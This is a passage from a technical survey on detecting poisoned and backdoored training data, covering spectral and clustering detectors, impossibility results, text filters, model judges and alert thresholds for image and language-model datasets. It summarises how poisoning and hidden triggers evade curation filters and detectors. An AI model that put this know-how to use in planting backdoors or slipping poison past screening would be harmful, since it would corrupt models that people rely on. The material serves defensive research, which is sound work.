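The late methods can still protect users if the team trains a trial network in isolation, uses it only to score the data, and then deletes it. This requires an extra training run, which delays the real one by however long the trial takes.

### How the spectral method depends on dose

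Suppose clean representations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones vary just as much around an average 6 standard deviations away. If a fraction e of the group is poisoned, the variance in the direction of the shift is

1 + e(1 − e) · 6².

This is a special case of a formula in Tran and colleagues' proof. At a dose of 5%, the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, and the poison creates the direction with by far the highest variance in the data. At 0.025%, the dose in the running example, the variance is 1.009.

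Chance alone can hide an increase this small. With 512 features and a million clean rows, random variation typically produces some direction with a variance of about 1.05. Real data also varies more in some directions than in others. In Tran and colleagues' clean bird images, the largest singular value, which measures spread along the direction that varies most, was 7% higher than the second largest. A 0.9% increase in another direction would not have made that direction the one with the most spread.

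The poisoned rows are equally far from the clean ones at both doses. If the team knew the right direction, a cut-off halfway between the clean and poisoned averages would catch nearly all the poisoned rows and flag only about 0.13% of the clean ones. But at a low dose, the method can't find that direction.

Smaller groups help here for the same reason as in drift tests. If all 250 poisoned rows are in a group of 5,000, the dose is 5% and the variance is 2.71. Within a label with 20,000 rows, the dose is 1.25% and the variance is 1.44, which is still above what chance would produce with 512 features. So the team should apply the method within each label and, where sources are large enough, within each source.

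Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poison from clean data if the distance between their averages is at least √(6/e) standard deviations, where e is the dose. The required distance is 11 standard deviations at a dose of 5% and 155 at 0.025%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may well succeed with a shift of 6 standard deviations at a dose of 5%, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

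Activation clustering has a similar limit. K-means splits the data to leave as little variation as possible within the two clusters. Cutting normally distributed clean data through the middle removes about 0.64 of the variance in one direction, while separating the poison removes e(1 − e)d², where e is the poisoned fraction of the data and d is the distance between the clean and poisoned averages in standard deviations. By this rough calculation, k-means separates the poison only if it is at least 3.7 standard deviations away when 5% of the data is poisoned, or about 50 when 0.025% is.

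### Results on image data

Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To one class they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small visible mark, equal to 5% or 10% of the class's clean images. Across 18 backdoors, the method removed 97% of the poisoned images at the 5% level and 99.8% at the 10% level. It missed the most, 57 of 250, when the backdoor was weakest. Even then, retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied, the method missed at most six poisoned images in any run.

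To achieve these detection rates, the algorithm discards a fixed number of images from each class, including many clean ones. With a correct guess of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing them hardly mattered on this dataset, but it could matter more where rare examples are valuable.

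Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. K-means put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters over 99% of the time, but a team would still need one of the three tests to recognise the poisoned cluster.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested several methods against the same attacks on CIFAR-10. They removed the examples each method flagged, trained a new network, and measured its accuracy on test images that carried the trigger. A clean network would score about 86%, so accuracy near that means the defence worked. The last column shows results for their own method, which looks for the feature with the strongest effect on the model.

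| Attack and share of training set | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 13% | 13% | – | 14% | 83% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

Spectral signatures stopped the attacks with correct labels but largely failed against those with wrong labels, the kind on which Tran and colleagues had reported success. The doses may explain part of this. Here, 5% means 5% of the whole dataset, or 2,500 images. If they all carry one label, they make up about a third of that class, which is no longer a small minority. Results also depend on the attack. Against another wrong-label attack at 1.5%, spectral signatures raised accuracy from 50% to 78%. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote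 their own version of the method, so differences in the code may also have contributed.

The strongest-feature method did well throughout, but few teams could accept the compute it required or the data it discarded. Each experiment involved training 100,000 networks on random parts of the data and then removing at least 10% of the training set.

Subtle triggers are harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that a clustering method could not separate poisoned CIFAR-10 images well from clean ones when the trigger was a single pixel. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the spectral approach for models of program code. All the attacks it tested succeeded every time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

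*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) criticises the field for testing defences almost exclusively on backdoored models. Most teams have clean data on most days, so they need to know how often a method raises a false alarm.

### When harmful examples look ordinary

All these detectors except RONI rely on the assumption that harmful examples look unusual by the detector's own measure. The usual argument is that an example resembling clean data would teach the model nothing new, so an attacker has to add something different. The assumption is reasonable for typing errors, random label flips and conspicuous triggers, but much weaker against an attacker who has planned for the detector.

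In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested attacks against five detectors, which used the class average, the slab, near neighbours, training loss and the subspace. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the detectors. Their own attacks, which took the detectors into account, raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, despite sanitization. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

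These detectors can miss poisoned examples because they judge each example separately, while an attacker can coordinate them. Each poisoned example can look normal, and it need not have a high loss under the poisoned model. Koh and colleagues note that anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, such as random noise.

The study's attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and the models were simple linear classifiers. The 3% dose was also high. In a batch of a million rows, it would be 30,000 rows, which could be enough for a KS drift test to detect. The study shows that passing these five detectors is no evidence that data is safe, but not that a complete monitor would miss the attack.

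*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers made detection easier by specifying which class to examine. The defence flagged 135 images in each test. For most of the class pairs tested, none of these were poisoned, although 135 random images would have included about 17 poisoned ones. In the best case, the defence found almost half of the poisoned images.

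A year later, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) tested outlier filtering against a clean-label attack designed to make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attack poisoned 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10. Discarding the most unusual 10% removed an average of 248 poisoned and 252 clean images, where random deletion would have removed about 200 and 300. Those chance figures imply that all the poisoned images were in one class of 5,000. The filter therefore caught about 12% of them, compared with 10% by chance, and discarding 20% caught only 23%. The average covers six runs with one kind of filter, but the paper's plots show why other distance-based filters would struggle too. In the network's representation, poisoned images were spread out much like clean ones.

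This kind of poison may become unusual later in training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest set of poisoned images that an attack needed. Of 500 such images, 8% were responsible for the attack's success when a network was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer of an existing network was trained. The effective images did not have the highest loss, and discarding high-loss examples mostly removed clean ones.

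The researchers found a better signal in the gradient, the direction and size of the change each example would make to the model's parameters. After a few epochs, or passes through the data, the gradients of the effective images no longer resembled each other or those of other images in their class. Repeatedly dropping such isolated examples during training sharply reduced the success of several attacks, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Because this signal appears only during training, a monitor at ingestion cannot use it, and the team has to build the check into the training run.

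### What the impossibility results prove

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a guessing game. With equal probability, a dataset of N examples is either entirely clean or contains a backdoored fraction, and the detector has to say which. They consider four detectors with increasing amounts of information:

- The weakest sees only the trained model and some extra clean examples.
- The next sees the training data itself, along with the extra clean examples.
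- A stronger one sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data.
- The strongest also knows the distribution of the backdoored examples.

Their main theorem concerns detectors that know the clean distribution exactly but not the backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector is wrong half the time on some combination of clean data and backdoor, even if the backdoored examples barely overlap with the clean ones. The result also applies to the two weaker detectors because they have less information.

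The theorem proves that every detector has a blind spot, but not that any single poison evades all detectors. The worst case may also involve an unusual clean distribution, so the theorem does not prove that a detector must fail on one particular company's purchases. The hidden examples need not harm a model either, though they do in a small demonstration by Pichler and colleagues. Half of the 150 training examples carried a backdoor that changed the classifier's decisions, yet a KS test on the detector's score gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.24.

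For a finite number of possible examples, M, the theorem gives a minimum dataset size. If the two distributions may overlap by up to β and the detector may be wrong with probability α, then N must be at least roughly

√(β · M · ln(1/(2α))).

With an overlap of 0.1% and an error probability of 10%, the minimum is about 60 examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements. It is at least a billion for Adult, a census table, and 10⁹⁴² for images of handwritten digits. The running example's six-field purchase schema permits around 10¹⁷ different rows if amounts are whole dollars and timestamps are exact to the second. Its minimum would be more than ten million rows, and the daily batch has one million.

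Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing a universal detector is "an exercise in futility", but they also say that detection can work in specific scenarios. Their results point to four assumptions that make it possible:

- There are few possible examples. A second theorem guarantees success here, but it also depends on the dose. With a million rows, a 5% dose and a 10% error probability, it covers data with up to 28 possible values. At 0.025%, it guarantees nothing.
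- Backdoored examples never take a value that clean ones can have. The minimum size then disappears. A schema check relies on this assumption when it rejects an unlisted country code.
- The team knows what the backdoored examples look like. It can then use the best possible statistical test for that attack. The limit on this test depends on the number of poisoned examples multiplied by how much they differ from clean ones, so a large clean batch does not by itself rule out success.
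- It is possible to learn from clean examples alone how to recognise anything that is not clean. Given enough clean examples, a detector can then come arbitrarily close to one that knows the backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an example instead of a theorem. They added hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. The network learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to another picture pushed its answer towards "cat". A detector has no obvious reason to reject these images, since cats in hats are plausible. Some triggers exist without any attacker. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet data can answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture, and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

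*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural backdoors and found that the silhouette scores of sets with and without backdoored images overlapped. Some clean sets scored higher than those containing backdoored images.

So a detector needs some assumption about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as

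s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k such examples. A feature is strong if one more example changes the model a lot. This suits backdoors because a successful one has to take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it within a limited number of examples.

The set of poisoned examples is provably the only solution to a particular optimisation problem if two conditions hold. The first is that the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature with equally many examples. The second is that a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough. Solving the problem exactly is impractical and requires knowing how many examples are poisoned, so the detection program searches for approximate solutions using several guesses at that number.

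The assumption failed at first in one of the eight experiments, where 5% of the images had wrong labels. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more no longer changed the model, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead restored the signal. The method would still miss a backdoor weaker than some natural feature, and would flag the clean examples with that feature instead.

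## Screening text for language models

A schema can check little in free text, so language-model developers use checks made for text. Which checks are practical depends mainly on how much text a team has.

### Pretraining text and fine-tuning sets

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining on text from across the web. Fine-tuning uses a far smaller set, usually pairs of an instruction and a response. On one processor, a check that takes a millisecond per page would finish a pretraining set of 260 million pages in three days. A check that takes a second per page would need more than eight years, but it could finish a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples in 14 hours at a second per example.

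More machines can speed up automated screening, but they don't reduce the number of flagged items that people have to review. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items would flag 260,000 pages in a web dataset of about 260 million, or 50 examples in a fine-tuning dataset of about 50,000. Pretraining pipelines therefore discard low-scoring pages automatically, while a fine-tuning team can quarantine the examples it flags and read them. Fine-tuning teams also tend to know who contributed each example, so they can compare contributors.

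### How the checks work

Hashing finds exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a common method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculates

J = (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text).

Two 100-word texts that differ by one word in the middle have 96 five-word sequences each and share 91. Their Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both texts, which is 91/101, or 0.90. Comparing every pair among 260 million pages would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. The usual shortcut, MinHash, applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps the smallest result. Two texts have the same smallest result with probability J. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching results estimates J to within a few hundredths, and the software only has to compare texts that share some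 results.

This method works poorly for finding a short passage repeated across long pages. Two otherwise unrelated 1,000-word pages that contain the same 37-word passage have a J below 0.02. To find such passages, a team has to compare paragraphs instead of pages.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th of N tokens, then

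perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

Averaging also weakens this check. If a model gives typical tokens on a 500-token page a probability of 1 in 20, replacing ten of them with gibberish to which it gives 1 in 10,000 raises the page's perplexity only from 20 to about 23. The perplexity of a 20-token window that contains all the gibberish is almost 450, so scoring short windows is much more sensitive. Scoring a token takes roughly two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes six. Scoring all the training text with a 100-million-parameter model would therefore add only about 0.3% to the computation needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model.

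Perplexity cannot detect a trigger that consists of ordinary language. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a defence that deletes a word if the rest of the text becomes more predictable without it. ONION relies on perplexity, but it cleans the prompts sent to a finished model, so this was not a test of screening training data. The backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time in 11 of 16 tests, including all four in which the trigger was a writing style. ONION also damaged ordinary prompts, and accuracy on one set of questions fell from about 75% to under 60%.

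Embedding checks apply the outlier scores used for tables and images to text embeddings. Quality classifiers are usually small models that developers train to separate text they want, such as encyclopaedia articles or educational pages, from random web pages. Many do little more than combine a learned number for each word, so they are fast enough to run on billions of pages. Poisoned text can easily get a high quality score if it is fluent.

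A language model can also act as a judge, reading each example along with instructions about what to look for and returning a label. If the judge is as large as the model being trained, reading all the data once adds about a third to the compute needed for one training pass. That rules out large judges for most pretraining text, but the compute is manageable for 50,000 examples.

The judge needs a description of what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1-mini first read up to 1,000 random examples and described any suspicious themes, then checked every example against that description. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 contains five on average and almost always at least one. If 250 of a million are poisoned, the sample has a 78% chance of containing none. Attackers may write text that gives the judge instructions, so a team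 should accept only a label from the judge and give it no access to other systems.

| Check | Cost | Can detect | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Low | Copied or lightly edited text | Licences, forms, news agency reports |
| Phrase frequencies | Low | Recurring words and phrases | New products, names, personal habits |
| Perplexity | One pass through a small model | Gibberish and odd strings | Code, tables, dialects, rare languages |
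| Embedding outliers | One pass through a small model | Unusual topics or styles | Legitimate specialist subjects |
| Quality classifier | Low | Spam and broken text | Informal but useful writing |
| Judge | High | Suspicious meaning | Harmless orders, unpleasant opinions |

### Finding a phrase that one contributor repeats

Phrase frequencies are the easiest of these signals to check by hand. Suppose 50 contributors each supply 1,000 conversations of 200 words, or 10 million words in total, and we compare them with an earlier set of the same size that people have reviewed. The invented phrase "harbour lantern" occurs four times in the earlier set and 64 times in the new one. One contributor supplied 60 of those 64 occurrences, each in a different conversation.

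Draganov and colleagues' filter compares the frequency of each word in the two sets, and the same calculation works for phrases:

ratio = (count in new text / words in new text) / ((count in reference + 1) / words in reference).

The added 1 prevents division by zero when a phrase is missing from the reference. For the whole new set, the ratio is 64/5, or 12.8. For the one contributor, who supplied 200,000 words, it is

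(60 / 200,000) / (5 / 10,000,000) = 600.

At the reference rate, the contributor would have used the phrase 0.08 times.

A high ratio alone is weak evidence. Any phrase that is missing from the reference and occurs once in this contributor's text, such as a typing error or an unfamiliar surname, has a ratio of 50. A sensible rule might therefore require that a phrase have a ratio above 100 and appear in at least ten conversations. Counting conversations instead of occurrences also prevents one long discussion of a lantern from triggering an alert.

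An analyst would then compare the 60 conversations with the contributor's other 940. If nearly all of the 60 responses recommend the same website and none of the others do, the phrase may be a trigger. But the contributor might work for a shop called Harbour Lantern and paste its standard reply into every conversation about it. The team can quarantine the 60 conversations while it asks the contributor about them.

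If all 50 contributors had used the phrase about equally often, none would have exceeded the limit of 100. The whole-set ratio would still be 12.8, so the team should check both levels, with a lower limit for the whole set. Neither check works if the trigger is a style or an idea that contributors can express in many different words.

To set the limit, Draganov and colleagues tried a series of thresholds, each 10% higher than the last, on a clean set. They chose the lowest at which no more than 5% of the clean examples contained a flagged word. A team can do the same with its own reviewed data, as long as it uses separate data for the reference and the calibration.

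### What ordinary curation removes

Web text passes through several filters before pretraining, and developers might hope that these also remove poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poison gets through. They replaced reader comments with test passages averaging 37.5 words, working in stored copies of web pages and not on live sites. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented collection of pretraining text.

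The first stage applied simple rules about web addresses, length, symbols and repetition. The second kept pages that contained at least two common English function words and had a probability above 65% of being English, according to a classifier. The third used a quality classifier with a different threshold for each topic.

| Filter | Pages passing, of those that reached it | Pages left, of those at the start |
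|---|---:|---:|
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| English | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| Quality | 47.1% | 5.5% |

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with test passages and 92.8% of the pages with natural comments. If the pipeline were used as a poison detector, these would be its detection rate and false-positive rate, respectively. Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the natural comments.

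If a million pages with comments included 1,000 poisoned ones, 55 poisoned pages and about 71,900 clean ones would survive at these rates. The poisoned share would fall only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The drop from 1,000 to 55 matters for simple backdoors, whose success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but discarding the same number of pages at random would achieve nearly the same drop. A filter that recognised poison would remove the 1,000 poisoned pages and keep most of the others.

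The filters score whole documents, so a 37-word passage has little influence on a long page's score. Deduplication also compared whole documents and made no difference to survival. Graf and colleagues repeatedly reworded passages using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly, as one would expect if the rest of the page largely determined the result. The measurements come from a single pipeline, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

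Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph of pages that had already passed the filters.

| Material in the page | Pages tested | Material surviving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Verbatim repetition after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
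| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the artificial strings but kept most of the claims, since a good paraphrase preserves meaning. In the third group, the harmful content survived in 70% of pages even though the trigger usually disappeared. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against triggers made of odd strings, but little against false statements. It also requires a model to generate the whole text again, which takes much more compute than reading it. A team that does this should keep the originals, because the rewritten pages may no longer contain the evidence an investigator needs.

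Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text and either dropping them or filtering them on their own. This would address the averaging problem. They also suggest flagging pages that accept unauthenticated contributions and comparing successive crawls of a page to find new user-submitted text. They did not test any of these measures.

### Tests of word frequencies and judges

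Draganov and colleagues tested their two filters on several kinds of fine-tuning data. In the "basic" tests, the filters had no information about the attack. In the "oracle" tests, the judge received a full description of it, and the word-frequency filter could use a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Test data | Word frequency: detected | Word frequency: false positives | Judge: detected | Judge: false positives |
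|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean data, basic | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
| Conspicuous trigger word, basic | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Hitler persona, oracle | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes, oracle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoded answers, oracle | – | – | 100% | 0% |

The last row covers two attacks, each tested with 1,035 encoded examples and 1,035 ordinary ones. For both attacks, the judge was GPT-5, which had the codebook as well as the description.

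Only the first two rows resemble the situation of a team that doesn't know what an attacker has done. In those rows, both filters caught every example with the conspicuous trigger, but the judge also flagged 7.8% of clean data, which would leave about 4,000 clean examples to review in a set of 52,000. The judge's 6.0% false positives in the second row were examples that were harmful even without the trigger, so a team would probably want to see them.

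Even in the oracle version, neither filter flagged more than 6% of the examples in datasets made up entirely of a covert kind of poison.

Other evidence suggests that judges raise many false alarms and can miss poison. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a model that looked for hidden instructions in emails. It flagged 242 of the emails it read from the American energy company Enron, or about 4%, although the text was not intentionally malicious. Informal or oddly formatted office emails can apparently look like attempts at manipulation.

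In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents analysed poisoned research datasets and flagged the poisoning in only 6.0% of 450 runs. The rate was 3.3% with a minimal prompt, 8.7% with a more targeted one and 6.0% with one that asked for critical scrutiny. These agents were doing research, not screening training data, but the result gives reason to doubt that telling a judge model to be more careful will help much.

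### Ten filters on a crowdsourced dataset

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) compared ten filters on a set of mathematics questions and answers with 5,040 benign examples and 100 poisoned ones. Nine of the filters came from running three anomaly detectors for text on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs. CVDD learns what normal text looks like, DATE trains a network on artificial tasks made from the text, and SIK looks for outliers among embeddings. Each of these nine filters flagged the most unusual 2% of examples. The tenth filter was a judge that read complete pairs.

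| Filter and text | Poisoned texts detected | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVDD, responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD, pairs | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE, instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK, responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Judge, pairs | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| The other five | 0% | 0% |

Furukawa and Oprea write that most configurations detected no poisoned examples, though their figures show this for only five of the ten. The best configuration, CVDD on responses, flagged about 38 poisoned texts and 65 benign ones, so it missed most of the poisoned texts. SIK on responses did no better than flagging 2% of texts at random.

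Going by its rates, the judge flagged about four poisoned examples and about 230 benign ones, a slightly higher share of the benign examples than of the poisoned ones. Its instructions covered relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. Poison that resembles a good answer can pass all of these tests, so little can be inferred from this result about a judge instructed to look for a particular attack.

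The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors. On instructions, DATE had a detection rate of 40% and a precision of 2%, which implies that it flagged two of only five distinct poisoned instructions in a set of roughly 5,000. The 100 poisoned examples therefore seem to have shared about five instructions, while nearly every benign example had its own instruction. Simply counting repeated instructions before deduplication might have worked better than all ten filters.

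### Newer detectors with better results

*GradSentry* reports the strongest recent results for screening examples before fine-tuning. For each example, the software calculates the gradient in the layer that produces the output. It then finds the gradient's 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the example would change that layer in different directions. If pⱼ is each value's share of their total, the score is

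H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16.

The score is 1 if all 16 values are equal, and 0.30 if one value makes up 85% of the total and the others 1% each. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the link to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions and raises the score. The software sets its threshold at the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear dip.

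Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on four question sets with four kinds of trigger. By default, 10% of the examples were poisoned. *GradSentry* detected every poisoned example in every setting and reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The table compares it with two methods that cluster examples, using the WebQA question set. The reported rates imply that WebQA had about 340 poisoned examples, and the false-positive rates are derived from the paper's other figures.

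| Method | Detected | Precision | Clean examples flagged | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CUBE | 100% | 33–36% | 20–23% | 0% |
| GraCeFul | 89–90% | About 100% | About 0% | 0% |
| *GradSentry* | 100% | 54–58% | 8–10% | 0% |

On this question set, GraCeFul protected the model equally well and discarded almost no clean data, even though it missed a tenth of the poison. However, *ProtegoFed* (2026) notes that clustering methods give biased results when there are few examples or when the groups are very unequal, as they may well be in a real attack. *GradSentry* avoids this problem by scoring each example separately, but its false positives matter more when poison is rare. If it wrongly flagged 9% of clean examples in a set of 50,000 with 250 poisoned ones, about 5% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned.

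The attacks were also unusually easy to recognise because every poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. A search for repeated phrases or links would presumably have found them all, including those with a subtle trigger. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show whether the gradient score would detect poison whose responses are varied and plausible. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, scoring 50,000 examples would take 17 to 42 minutes, but scoring 260 million pages on the same hardware would take two to five months.

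A promising filter can also fail. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) screened training data for models that write hardware designs, using one classifier to assess the wording of each request and another to examine the structure of the circuit. The poisoned circuits all derived from 70 known examples, which should have helped the defence. Yet filtering reduced the attack's success only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in the other. Rewriting users' requests to the finished models, without any filtering, reduced it to 37% and 40%. Using both defences reduced it to 33% and 37%, so the filtering added little.

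Some methods look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of scoring each example. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. A separate tool breaks a model's internal representation into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as formality or flattery. Statistical tests identify the concepts that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. This can reveal a weak tendency spread over thousands of ordinary-looking answers. The tests also pick up legitimate differences, such as greater accuracy, so a person has to decide which concepts the model should learn.

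Bhalla and colleagues altered the data for 5% of prompts to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, then tested ways to suppress them. Most of the methods substantially reduced the traits. But 5% is a large share of prompts to alter. The researchers also knew which trait they had added, so the experiment did not test whether a team would have discovered the problem.

Training-influence methods estimate which examples caused a particular output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost 100% precision for one such method, RepT, on 5,000 examples of which 5% were poisoned with a single trigger word. Gradient-based methods did poorly on the same data. RepT needs a fine-tuned model and a prompt that already produces the bad behaviour, so it is for tracing poison after someone has noticed an attack. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns that influence estimates for language models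 can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing examples. A team should therefore retrain without the suspected examples and check whether the behaviour disappears.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also detects poisoning after training, but it audits the model without tracing individual examples. When the auditor knew which task the attacker had targeted, the method detected 49 of 53 successful attacks on Llama models and 46 of 49 on Qwen models. It flagged 1 of 30 clean models in one group and 2 of 48 in another at least once in three runs. When the auditor didn't know the task, the method had to identify it, and 20 of its 81 reports on poisoned Qwen models named the wrong task. A team could run such an audit on a trial model before release but would still have to find the poisoned examples in the data.

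## Setting thresholds and acting on alerts

A detector assigns scores, and the team has to choose the score at which it flags something and decide what to do next.

### Rare poison and false flags

In the running example, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned rows and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has a precision of only 2.2%, with 225 true flags and about 9,998 false ones. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula

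precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r)),

where R is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and r the base rate, here the share of rows that are poisoned. When poison is this rare, a better detection rate hardly helps. Catching all 250 poisoned rows would raise precision only to 2.4%, whereas reducing false positives makes a large difference:

| False-positive rate | Clean rows flagged | Precision at 90% detection |
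|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,998 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 96% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects computer break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

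*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends relating false positives to the number of clean cases to show how much work they create. One analyst spending two minutes on each row would need about 42 working days to review 9,998 false flags, but a new batch arrives every day.

A check on whole batches can have low precision and still be useful. Suppose one daily batch in 1,000 is poisoned, and a check flags 90% of poisoned batches and 1% of clean ones. Its precision is only about 8%, but it raises about four alerts a year, few enough for a team to investigate them all.

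False alerts can also lead people to ignore real ones. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described growing tired of false alerts and silencing them. One guessed that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and admitted to ignoring most of them.

### Thousands of tests a day

If a team tests 20,000 features a day at the 5% level, it should expect about 1,000 false alerts on a day when nothing has changed. When features are correlated, the average is still 1,000, but false alerts come in bursts.

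The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A feature then triggers an alert only if its p-value is below 0.0000025, and the chance of any false alert on a clean day is at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For a normally distributed statistic, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.71 standard errors. A change that shifts the statistic by 3 standard errors triggers an alert 85% of the time without the correction but only 4% of the time with it. Getting back to 85% would take almost four times as much data.

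In the running example, a team that checks 100 fields in each of 200 sources would run 20,000 tests. In a source with 5,000 rows, correcting for that many tests raises the number of poisoned rows a KS test needs, in the best case for the defender, from 136 to 261. The 250 poisoned rows would then stay below the threshold even if they all came from that source. If the team checked only the six fields in the purchase schema, it would run 1,200 tests, and each would need 232 poisoned rows. Adding less important fields can therefore cause the team to miss poisoning it could otherwise have detected in important ones.

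The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alerts that are false, say to 10%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 · k/m, and raises alerts for the first k features. If a bug gives 50 of 20,000 features very small p-values, the threshold rises to at least 0.00025, fifty times the threshold for a single feature. This helps detect bugs that break many features at once, but does little for poison that disturbs one feature, because with k = 1 the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

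A team can also set a maximum false-alarm rate and choose the most useful set of checks that stays within it. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) does this for each column of a table, using statistics from about 30 earlier batches. Suppose that, on average, 90% of a column's values are present, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits of 85% and 95% give a false-alarm rate of at most (1/5)², or 4%. This guarantee is very cautious. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would require limits almost 32 standard deviations from the average, compared with 3.3 for a normal distribution. The paper therefore uses the normal distribution for statistics that are sums or averages, such as the share of values present.

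The software then damages copies of the column in 60 ways, for example by adding empty values or changing the units. It adds checks one at a time, each time choosing the one that detects the most new faults relative to its false-alarm rate, until it has used up the false-alarm budget. With a budget of 0.01% per column, a run over 20,000 columns would produce at most two false alarms on average.

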